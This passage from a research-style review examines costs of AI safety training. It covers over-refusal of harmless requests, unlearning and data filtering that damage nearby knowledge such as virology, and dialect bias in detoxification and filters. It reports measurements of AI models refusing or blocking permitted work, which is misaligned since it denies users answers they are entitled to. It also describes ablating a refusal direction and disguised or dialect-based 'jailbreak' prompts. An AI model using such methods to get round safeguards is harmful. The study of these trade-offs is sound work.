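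Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request to explain the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal office documents. The loss falls when the model makes the refusal more likely, but nothing in the example shows which words made the request harmful. The model can therefore associate refusal with "break into" and "steal", but also with filing cabinets, office documents and requests to explain steps. If no request that gets an ordinary answer mentions filing cabinets, nothing corrects the association with them. A user who later asks how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally may get a refusal.

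Xue and colleagues call what remains after removing the harmful part a refusal trigger. To obtain triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request as a harmless one with as much of the original content as possible, and kept only rewrites that GPT-4o was willing to answer. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had almost no refusals to begin with, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{refusal})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{answer})$$

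where ℓ is the loss on a single response. With α = 1, the model trains only on harmful requests, and it went on to refuse every trigger, as it might if it had simply learned to refuse everything. The more informative test set α to 0.2, which gives the harmless examples most of the weight. The model then refused 71.4% of the triggers, compared with 3.6% before training.

Paraphrasing the triggers while keeping all their content hardly changed this rate (70.6%). Dropping one element of the content lowered it to 64.3%, and freely dropping several lowered it to 45.4%. The association therefore seems to depend more on what a request is about than on its exact words. In another model, Xue and colleagues found that the harmless requests the model refused produced internal activity more similar to that of the triggers than the ones it answered did. This correlation fits the explanation but does not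 establish the cause.

Their remedy is to base the harmless requests used in training on the triggers. The table compares 248 of these requests with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a widely used dataset of instructions and answers.

| Training of Llama 3 | Everyday requests refused | Grade-school math problems refused | Difficult OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
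| No safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Harmful requests and Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Harmful requests and triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The 248 targeted examples reduced over-refusal far more than the 22,000 general ones. A likely reason is that a model can easily tell Alpaca requests from harmful ones by topic and style, so it never has to learn what makes a request harmful. To answer one request about filing cabinets and refuse another, it has to use the intent behind them. Image researchers used the same idea when they trained networks on digits that had been altered so that their correct label changed.

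However, the remedy raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 1.4% to 8.0%. The model also still refused far more harmless requests than before safety training, although the paper's text describes refusals as falling below their original level. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because a model that refuses almost all grade-school math problems is much worse than the ones developers release. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses instead of giving it examples to copy, the Alpaca version refused no math problems and only 6.7% of everyday requests. For this version, the triggers still cut refusals of the difficult OR-Bench prompts from 98.5% to 57.1%, but the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

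### The wording of refusals

Kim and Kim fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the refusals. A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation of the danger. The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each column covers two benchmarks, and the harmless requests all resemble harmful ones.

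| Refusals in the training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement, then explanation | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Explanation, then statement | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
| Statement only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Explanation only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Removing the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal. The model trained on explanations alone gave instructions for blowing up a balloon, but when asked about blowing up a house, it warned that doing so was illegal and dangerous.

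Kim and Kim argue that stock statements make models rely on superficial cues. The same sentence fits every harmful request, so the model can learn when to produce it without working out what is wrong with each request. An explanation that counterfeiting money is illegal fits only some requests, so producing it depends more on the request's content. The result for explanations that name the requested action supports this argument.

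The models became only slightly less safe. The share of harmful requests they answered rose by up to 4 percentage points for Llama and 6 for Mistral, but neither model became easier to manipulate on four benchmarks of harmful and disguised requests.

Refusal wording can also mislead the separate guard models that developers use to screen responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that many guard models treat this wording as a sign that a response is harmless, probably because their training data almost always labels refusals as harmless.

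### More refusals without false refusals

Training can also increase refusals sharply without detectable over-refusal. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 examples to train three models to decline questions about an image when it did not contain enough information to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 14–35%, depending on the model, to 88–95%.

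As a control, the researchers asked the models to explain what was in each of 176 test images. None of the models refused any of these requests, regardless of which of the four training methods was used. Their accuracy on a general test of image understanding did not change measurably.

This is good evidence that training a model to decline some requests need not make it decline everything. It is weaker evidence about the over-refusal described above, because these models were learning to recognize missing information rather than harm, and the control was a single easy request unlike the unanswerable questions. According to the trigger account, over-refusal should be most common among requests similar to those a model has learned to refuse, so answerable questions in the same style about the same images would have been a harder test.

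Some training methods also caused models to decline a request and attempt an answer in the same response. This happened in up to a third of a model's responses, so a high refusal rate did not always mean that the model had declined without attempting an answer.

### Whether the ability to answer survives

Several results suggest that over-refusal suppresses the ability to answer without destroying it. Adding "Could you please" was enough to make the R2D2 model tell a story. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when a model over-refuses, words that would begin an answer are still among its likely next words, but the model doesn't select them. The paper's remedy adjusts word selection without retraining. On average, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and slightly increased refusals of malicious ones.

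Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, recorded a model's activity on requests it should decline and on harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a refusal direction r, scaled to length 1. To remove it from the activity x at any point in the model, they replaced x with

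$$x' = x-(x\cdot r)\,r$$

which leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Their test set included 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused exactly half. After they removed the direction derived from safety refusals, the model refused almost none of them.

The model could evidently still answer, which would be impossible if safety training had erased the relevant knowledge, as some other methods try to do. But the measurements covered only whether the model answered, so safety training may have made its answers worse.

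Removing the direction also eliminated most refusals of harmful requests. Strengthening it raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together toward 100%. The researchers derived eleven directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, but strengthening any of them produced nearly the same trade-off. Adjusting these directions changes how readily a model refuses without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

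Judging whether to answer may be the harder problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models' internal activity does not effectively separate malicious requests from the harmless ones they refuse. If so, a model may still be able to answer a harmless request but unable to recognize that it should. Better training examples may help, as the results with triggers and specific explanations suggest.

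### Rewarding safe answers

OpenAI changed the training objective itself. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training depends too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3 model, which had refusal training, gave a detailed answer to a technically worded question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information.

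Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead of the request. One score, s, measures how well the response complies with the safety policy, from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance. Another, h, measures how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. A safe alternative or a well-explained refusal can count as helpful. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r=h\times s$$

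For example, a detailed answer to a risky question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which also gives 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Refusing everything no longer satisfies the objective, because a response must be both safe and useful to earn a high reward.

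Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe responses, and its safe responses were slightly more helpful. On malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe overall, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly less serious.

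GPT-5's rate of safe responses to dual-use prompts was also 9 percentage points higher than o3's, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison of matched models is better evidence for the method.

In a separate test, people rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the matched refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time; the rest were ties.

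These results come from the company that developed the method, and they do not directly measure over-refusal. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so part of the gain may come from more informative refusals. On harmless prompts, where over-refusal would matter most, the matched models differed only slightly.

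### When some over-refusal is worth accepting

If a harmful answer could contribute to mass casualties, refusing many harmless requests may be better than answering one harmful one. Suppose a fraction p of the people who send a certain request would use the answer to cause harm. Let H be the average harm that the answer would add in those cases, and B the benefit to each legitimate user. Refusing is better on average if

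$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If H is a million times B, it is better to refuse even when only one request in 100,000 is malicious, although almost every refusal would then turn away a harmless request. If a request could cause only minor harm, with H equal to B, refusing makes sense only if most of the people asking are malicious.

This is a strong argument for caution about detailed help with biological weapons, where Yuan and colleagues note that most high-risk questions could also come from legitimate researchers. But H includes only the harm the answer itself would add, which is small if the same information is easy to find elsewhere. And B can be large if a refusal delays work on a vaccine.

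The argument also holds only if refusing prevents the harm. A model that reacts to superficial cues may refuse an honest student who phrases a question badly and eventually answer a determined attacker who keeps rewording the request. Airavata refused many harmless requests and still produced harmful content.

The choice is easier if a model can give part of an answer. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones, the safe-completion model was as safe as the matched refusal model. Its safe responses also scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale. Partial answers cannot remove the trade-off entirely, because some legitimate researchers need the details that would make an answer dangerous.

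## Removing dangerous knowledge and what goes with it

A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still have the knowledge to help, and anyone who gets past the refusal can use it. Developers can instead try to make the model unable to help. They can use unlearning, which is further training that disrupts a finished model's knowledge of a subject, or filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject. Either approach can also leave the model without knowledge that doctors, biologists and security researchers need.

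### Unlearning after training

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, measured dangerous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the public ones cover related knowledge, such as techniques a weapons program would need. The researchers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public ones seem to be a reasonable substitute.

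Their unlearning method, CUT, changes a model's internal activity on dangerous texts and tries to keep it the same on other texts:

1. Give the original model two prompts, one calling it a novice at some subject and the other calling it an expert. The subject might be bioterrorism, or penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Subtract the activity for the expert prompt from the activity for the novice prompt. The result, h, is a direction that stands for not knowing the subject.
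2. Collect a forget set F of texts on the dangerous subjects. For biology, these were research papers behind the questions. For computer security, they were passages about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
3. Collect a retain set R of texts that represent everything the model should still know. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles.
4. Train the model to minimize a forget term plus α times a retain term:

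$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big\|M(x)-\big(M_0(x)+c\,h\big)\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big\|M(x)-M_0(x)\big\|^2$$

M₀(x) is the original model's activity at one layer when it processes text x, and M(x) is the corresponding activity in the model being trained. The forget term pulls the activity on dangerous texts a distance c along the novice direction. The retain term penalizes any change in activity on the other texts.

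Suppose the layer has only two numbers, its original activity on a dangerous text is (3, 1), h is (−0.1, 0.02), and c is 50. The target is then (−2, 2), and the penalty for leaving the activity unchanged is 5² + 1² = 26. If α is 5,000, as it was for one of the models, the penalty for shifting the activity on a Wikipedia article by 0.1 is 50. Training therefore strongly discourages changes to the activity on such articles. But a chapter from a virology textbook is in neither set, so neither term directly penalizes changing the activity on it.

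CUT was much more precise than earlier unlearning methods. One earlier method lowered a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, from 58.5% to 45.2%, but lowered its score on the dangerous biology questions only from 65.5% to 59.5%. The table shows CUT's effect on two models. Guessing would give 25% on every row.

| Questions | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Yi-34B, before and after |
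| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| Dangerous computer security | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 47.0% | 67.0% → 52.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |

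Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell almost to the level of random guessing. To check whether the models still contained the answers but were not outputting them, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the answers from the models' internal activity. It did only slightly better than chance. However, they warn that CUT does not protect models whose weights are public. Unlearning therefore suppresses knowledge more thoroughly than refusal training, but may not remove it completely.

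### Damage to nearby subjects

Overall scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points for Zephyr and 3.9 for Yi, but both models dropped to about the level of guessing on virology. Yi also lost 38 points on computer security. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, that loss lowers the overall score by less than 0.7 points, just as lower accuracy on one image class barely changes a classifier's average.

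Some of the virology questions may test knowledge that Li and colleagues meant to remove, so part of this drop could be intended. But they conclude that CUT removes too much, including introductory virology and computer security.

The retain set is one likely cause. The researchers had collected texts on general biology and computing for it, but found that CUT worked better with Wikipedia articles, because texts close to the dangerous subjects could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. As a result, the retain set contained little information about where dangerous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. Refusal training has a similar weakness when its harmless examples are nothing like the harmful ones.

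Li and colleagues also tried removing harmless subjects from Zephyr and measured the effect on related ones:

| Subject removed | Accuracy on it | Related subject | Accuracy on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% |

Removing law destroyed most of the model's knowledge of jurisprudence, which is nearly the same subject. The model seems to have kept its knowledge of mathematics when physics was removed, but this is weak evidence because it was not much better than guessing at mathematics before the removal.

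Li and colleagues did not try to make the model unlearn dangerous chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to its general abilities.

### Why another study found almost no loss

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more encouraging result. After unlearning, two models still gave detailed and useful answers to 97 and 99 out of 100 harmless questions related to the knowledge they were meant to lose.

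Safe Unlearning makes a model less likely to produce the wording of known harmful answers, trains it to refuse the requests that prompted them, and uses ordinary conversations to preserve its other abilities. Training on only 100 harmful requests also protected the models on harmful subjects absent from the training data. The method cut the share of such requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully from 67.8% to 0.8% when the researchers disguised them with ten standard prompts.

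The results probably differ mainly because of the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each harmful request and its answer, then write a harmless question that used similar knowledge. A request about pirating films without getting caught led to a question about the legal uses of a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address. A request about poisoning a city's water led to a question about how water systems work. Such facts are common knowledge and appear in many training documents, whereas a virology exam tests specialist facts closely related to the ones that CUT removes.

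CUT disrupts a model's activity on whole fields of technical writing, while Safe Unlearning targets particular answers, many of which describe ordinary crimes. Their standards of success also differ, since a general explanation can be useful without containing the specific fact needed to answer a multiple-choice question.

After Safe Unlearning, the Llama model answered 97% of GPT-4o's harmless questions but refused 29.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 4.0% before. It probably still had most of the knowledge needed to answer the prompts it refused, so this is over-refusal rather than lost knowledge, but a user gets no answer either way. Zhang and colleagues leave a systematic study of lost harmless knowledge to future work.

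### Filtering the training data

A developer who filters dangerous documents out of the training data does not have to remove the knowledge later, but must decide which documents are dangerous before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

They began with about 15,000 papers on the kind of biology that the WMDP questions test. They used a language model to extract technical terms from these papers and kept 6,178 that were much more common there than in other biology papers. Their filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest version deleted all flagged documents, about 35 million of the 410 million in the main training set. Other versions passed flagged documents to a small classifier and put back those it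 classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers tested the models' dangerous knowledge in two ways. In the first test, the prompt contained the question and all four possible answers. In the second, it contained only the question, and the researchers checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The second test is harder to pass without knowledge of the subject, because the model cannot compare the options.

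| Filter | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Terms, with the classifier in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

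With the options hidden, all three filters reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. General knowledge hardly changed. Two of the filtered models had a higher average score than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the gain came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which reveals little about what a model knows of biology.

Filtering also withstood more than ten times as much tampering, by the researchers' measure, as the best safeguards they added after training. This is a major advantage for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

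The effect on neighboring knowledge is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to measure how much ordinary biology the models kept, and found that filtering had only a small effect. But they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous questions. That is reasonable for testing unrelated knowledge, but it excludes the biology subject that CUT damaged most. The experiment therefore does not show that filtering does less damage than unlearning to the closest subjects.

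The models were also fairly weak. The unfiltered one answered only 45% of the general knowledge questions correctly, so it may have had little specialist knowledge to lose. A model that could help a working virologist would have more.

The deleted documents show more directly what else the filter removes. In a labeled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. That share is probably lower in ordinary web text, where dangerous documents are much rarer. Even with the classifier, the filter deleted a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an article on combining antibiotics. It also deleted a report on oil prices during the pandemic and an entry about a canceled basketball tournament.

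The researchers chose to delete too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to make fewer mistakes. Losing many papers on hepatitis could matter to a doctor, though losing the basketball tournament does not matter. A better classifier would help with the hepatitis papers only if its developers had decided that such papers should stay.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as the details of a laboratory technique. It seems less effective against general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from many sources.

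### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model whose training data it had filtered for hacking. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training because it planned to publish the model's weights. It also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

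| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The uncut version had gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them.

The timing of the cuts may be one reason. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after the initial training on a large body of text. The company therefore probably removed the hacking material only from post-training, and the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned.

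How well filtering works probably also depends on the kind of ability. A biology question may depend on a fact that appears in only a few papers. Exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on reading code, finding mistakes and trying things out, which a model also practices when it learns to program. Removing texts about attacks leaves those skills in place, and removing the skills would make the model a worse programmer. Filtering may therefore have only a modest effect on hacking unless developers accept a large loss of programming ability.

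The hacking scores do not show what security teams lost. Testing both versions on defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in a company's own code, would help show this.

### What defenders lose

In computer security, defenders use much of the same knowledge as attackers. The subjects Li and colleagues chose to remove include penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis, which are all routine work for defenders. The researchers acknowledge that removing such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

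Li and colleagues think biology is easier to divide, because some knowledge is mainly useful for attacks. A model could forget the history of biological weapons programs, for example, without becoming much worse at helping to develop treatments. But 345 of their 1,520 biology questions concern viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Doctors use these in gene therapy. They recognize this benefit, but doubt that the general public gains much from easy access to the information. That may be right for most users, but a researcher developing a gene therapy would benefit from it.

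These losses are easy to miss because specialists send few of the requests. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model receives a million legitimate requests, 1% of them from specialists. At first it wrongly blocks 1% of other people's requests and none of the specialists'. A new safeguard then wrongly blocks 30% of the specialists' requests and changes nothing for anyone else:

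| Illustration | Requests | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 10,000 | 0 (0%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 9,900 (1%) | 9,900 (1%) |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 9,900 (0.99%) | 12,900 (1.29%) |

The overall rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer who checked 1,000 random requests would probably not notice, because chance commonly moves the rate by that much in a sample of this size. Checking 100 requests from specialists would reveal the problem, because about 30 of them would be blocked.

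A model that blocks 30% of a specialist's requests can also disrupt more than 30% of their tasks. If a task takes five requests and the model blocks each one independently with a probability of 30%, it will block at least one request in about 83% of tasks (1 − 0.7⁵).

Removed knowledge can be even harder to notice than a blocked request. After a refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology may answer anyway and be wrong, and counting refusals would not detect these errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a version of Safe Unlearning without the reward for refusing answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. A user would easily notice that, but might not notice a plausible wrong answer about a virus.

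None of these experiments had biologists or security researchers use the altered models in their own work, so the evidence on what specialists lose comes mostly from exam questions. The biology requests in *RefusalBench* are closer to real work, but that study measured refusals, not lost knowledge. A better test would have specialists do real tasks with both the original and the altered model, without knowing which was which, and compare their accuracy and speed.

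### Access for vetted users

Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users the original. Before approving someone, the developer would verify who they are and what they intend to do. Virologists and security professionals could then keep the abilities they need, while most attackers would get only the unlearned model.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a related arrangement, in which Anthropic offers two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for computer security and biology, while organizations that work in computer security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The split restricts access to dangerous abilities without removing them, so it avoids the damage that unlearning does to nearby subjects. However, Fable's safeguards can still block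 legitimate requests, and an attacker who got past them could reach the dangerous knowledge.

Filtering the training data makes it harder to give trusted users separate access, because the developer has no unfiltered model to offer them unless it trains a second one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the filtered model consult a database of specialist papers, but only when it is working for a trusted user.

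In all these arrangements, someone has to decide whom to trust. A large hospital or security company can probably prove its identity and purpose easily. A student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a country where the developer has no office may find this much harder, even if their work is equally legitimate. The share of specialists whom the developer approves therefore matters as much as the existence of the program. In the illustration above, approval might restore full access for half of the specialists. If they sent half of the specialist requests, the model would still wrongly block 1,500 requests, all from people without approval.

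Vetted access also depends on the developer's control of the model. Once the weights are public, everyone has the same version, so a developer who removes knowledge from an open-weight model removes it for defenders as well. The case for removal is strongest when the knowledge could contribute to mass casualties and few people have a legitimate use for it. It is weaker for most hacking knowledge, because defenders need it every day and filtering reduced it only slightly in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

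## Minority dialects and less common opinions

Training a language model to avoid toxic text can make it worse at handling harmless text in African American English (AAE). *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) showed this with GPT-2, an early language model. Preference training can similarly suppress less common opinions. In theory, an answer that 30% of people prefer can almost disappear from a model's output.

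### Detoxification and dialect

Xu and colleagues tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. All of them depend on online comments that people had labeled as toxic or nontoxic:

- DAPT continues the model's training on nontoxic comments only, so that it forgets toxic language.
- PPLM trains a classifier to recognize toxicity from the model's internal activity. As the model writes, PPLM adjusts that activity to lower the classifier's toxicity score.
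- GeDi combines GPT-2's probabilities for the next token with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic comments.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

To find out what else these methods changed, the researchers measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

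where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Detoxification should raise perplexity on toxic text and leave it unchanged on other text.

The test used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. The AAE tweets came from an earlier study, which hired crowdworkers to rewrite them in White-Aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. Detoxification raised perplexity on nontoxic tweets in both dialects, but more on those in AAE, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. With GeDi at a strong setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on AAE.

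Tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", showed the same pattern. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on these tweets and by 2.1 on nontoxic tweets in White-Aligned English. This comparison is less exact because the two sets of tweets did not have matching content. Some of the rise in every group probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets.

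Crowdworkers then compared the models' continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect, with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but most of them wrote less fluently, and quality was lower after AAE prompts. When judging which continuation stayed on topic better, raters chose GeDi's half as often after AAE prompts as after the others. Crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAE, which weakens these ratings as evidence.

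Only DAPT changes GPT-2's parameters. The other three methods steer or select its output, so they suppress its ability to use AAE without destroying it.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels. People who don't know AAE often mistake it for offensive language, and many toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. A classifier can therefore lower its error on the labeled comments by treating dialect and identity words as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. In a 2019 study, models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets, and annotators labeled fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. A 2022 study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

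Better labels could fix much of this, but a perturbation budget removes weak image features even when every label is right.

### Newer models and filters

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find differences between dialects, but not always in the same direction, and few of the tests show that safety training is the cause.

Preference training often uses a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to score answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately 17 reward models picked the better of two answers. Translating the prompts and answers into African American English with fixed rules lowered average accuracy by 4 percentage points. All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher on average.

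However, on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, nine models favored the AAE version, six favored the mainstream version and two had no clear preference. The rule-based translations may have sounded unnatural, so the first results probably overstate the bias. The human-written texts had no prompts, so they are an imperfect check.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six open-weight models continue real tweets in African American English (AAE). All six had lower perplexity on a standard English continuation than on an AAE one. When the models had to choose between the two, Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose AAE 63% of the time. The perplexity gap may overstate the bias, because another language model wrote the standard English versions, and such text may be unusually easy for language models to predict.

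Some of the difference exists before safety training begins. Deas, Vente and colleagues found in *Data Caricatures* (2025) that AAE made up as little as 0.007% of the documents in pretraining datasets, and that most automated filters were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE. Safety training may reduce some differences. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 without safeguards adjusted the style of its explanations to AAE users more than the standard version did.

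Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma-3 to complete about 2,200 sentences on sensitive subjects. It was 7.5 percentage points more likely to decline when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. Nearly all of these responses were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than safety refusals. The model evaded 630 requests when users said they were Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English with no stated identity, and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity. The researchers call the drop from 630 to 116 a "dialect jailbreak", but most of it came from leaving out the identity, not from using the dialect.

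The evidence of bias is stronger for separate filters that screen text for harm. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) translated prompts for image generators into five English dialects. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount did not explain the increases.

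OpenAI's moderation filter erred in the other direction, catching 26.9% of harmful prompts in AAE compared with 30.0% in standard English.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a harder test. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight language models and moderation systems with community members' judgments of 300 posts. Agreement was close to chance, and worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, a filter designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The community members had assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which a filter often can't tell from a post.

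Adding a sentence to another filter's policy to permit reclaimed language lowered the filter's average harm score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. The filter flagged fewer harmless posts mainly because it had become more lenient overall, so it could also miss more hate speech.

### How preference training can remove an answer

Wrong labels explain much of the bias against dialects. A minority's preferred answer can disappear even when every label is right.

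In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score r(y) for each answer y. Training then maximizes the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage, called the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, KL measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

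$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

To find the rewards, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this into the optimum gives the odds of A against B:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

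Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, 70% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The odds of A over B become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model gives B about 0.02% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives a formula of this kind and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often B appears for other values.

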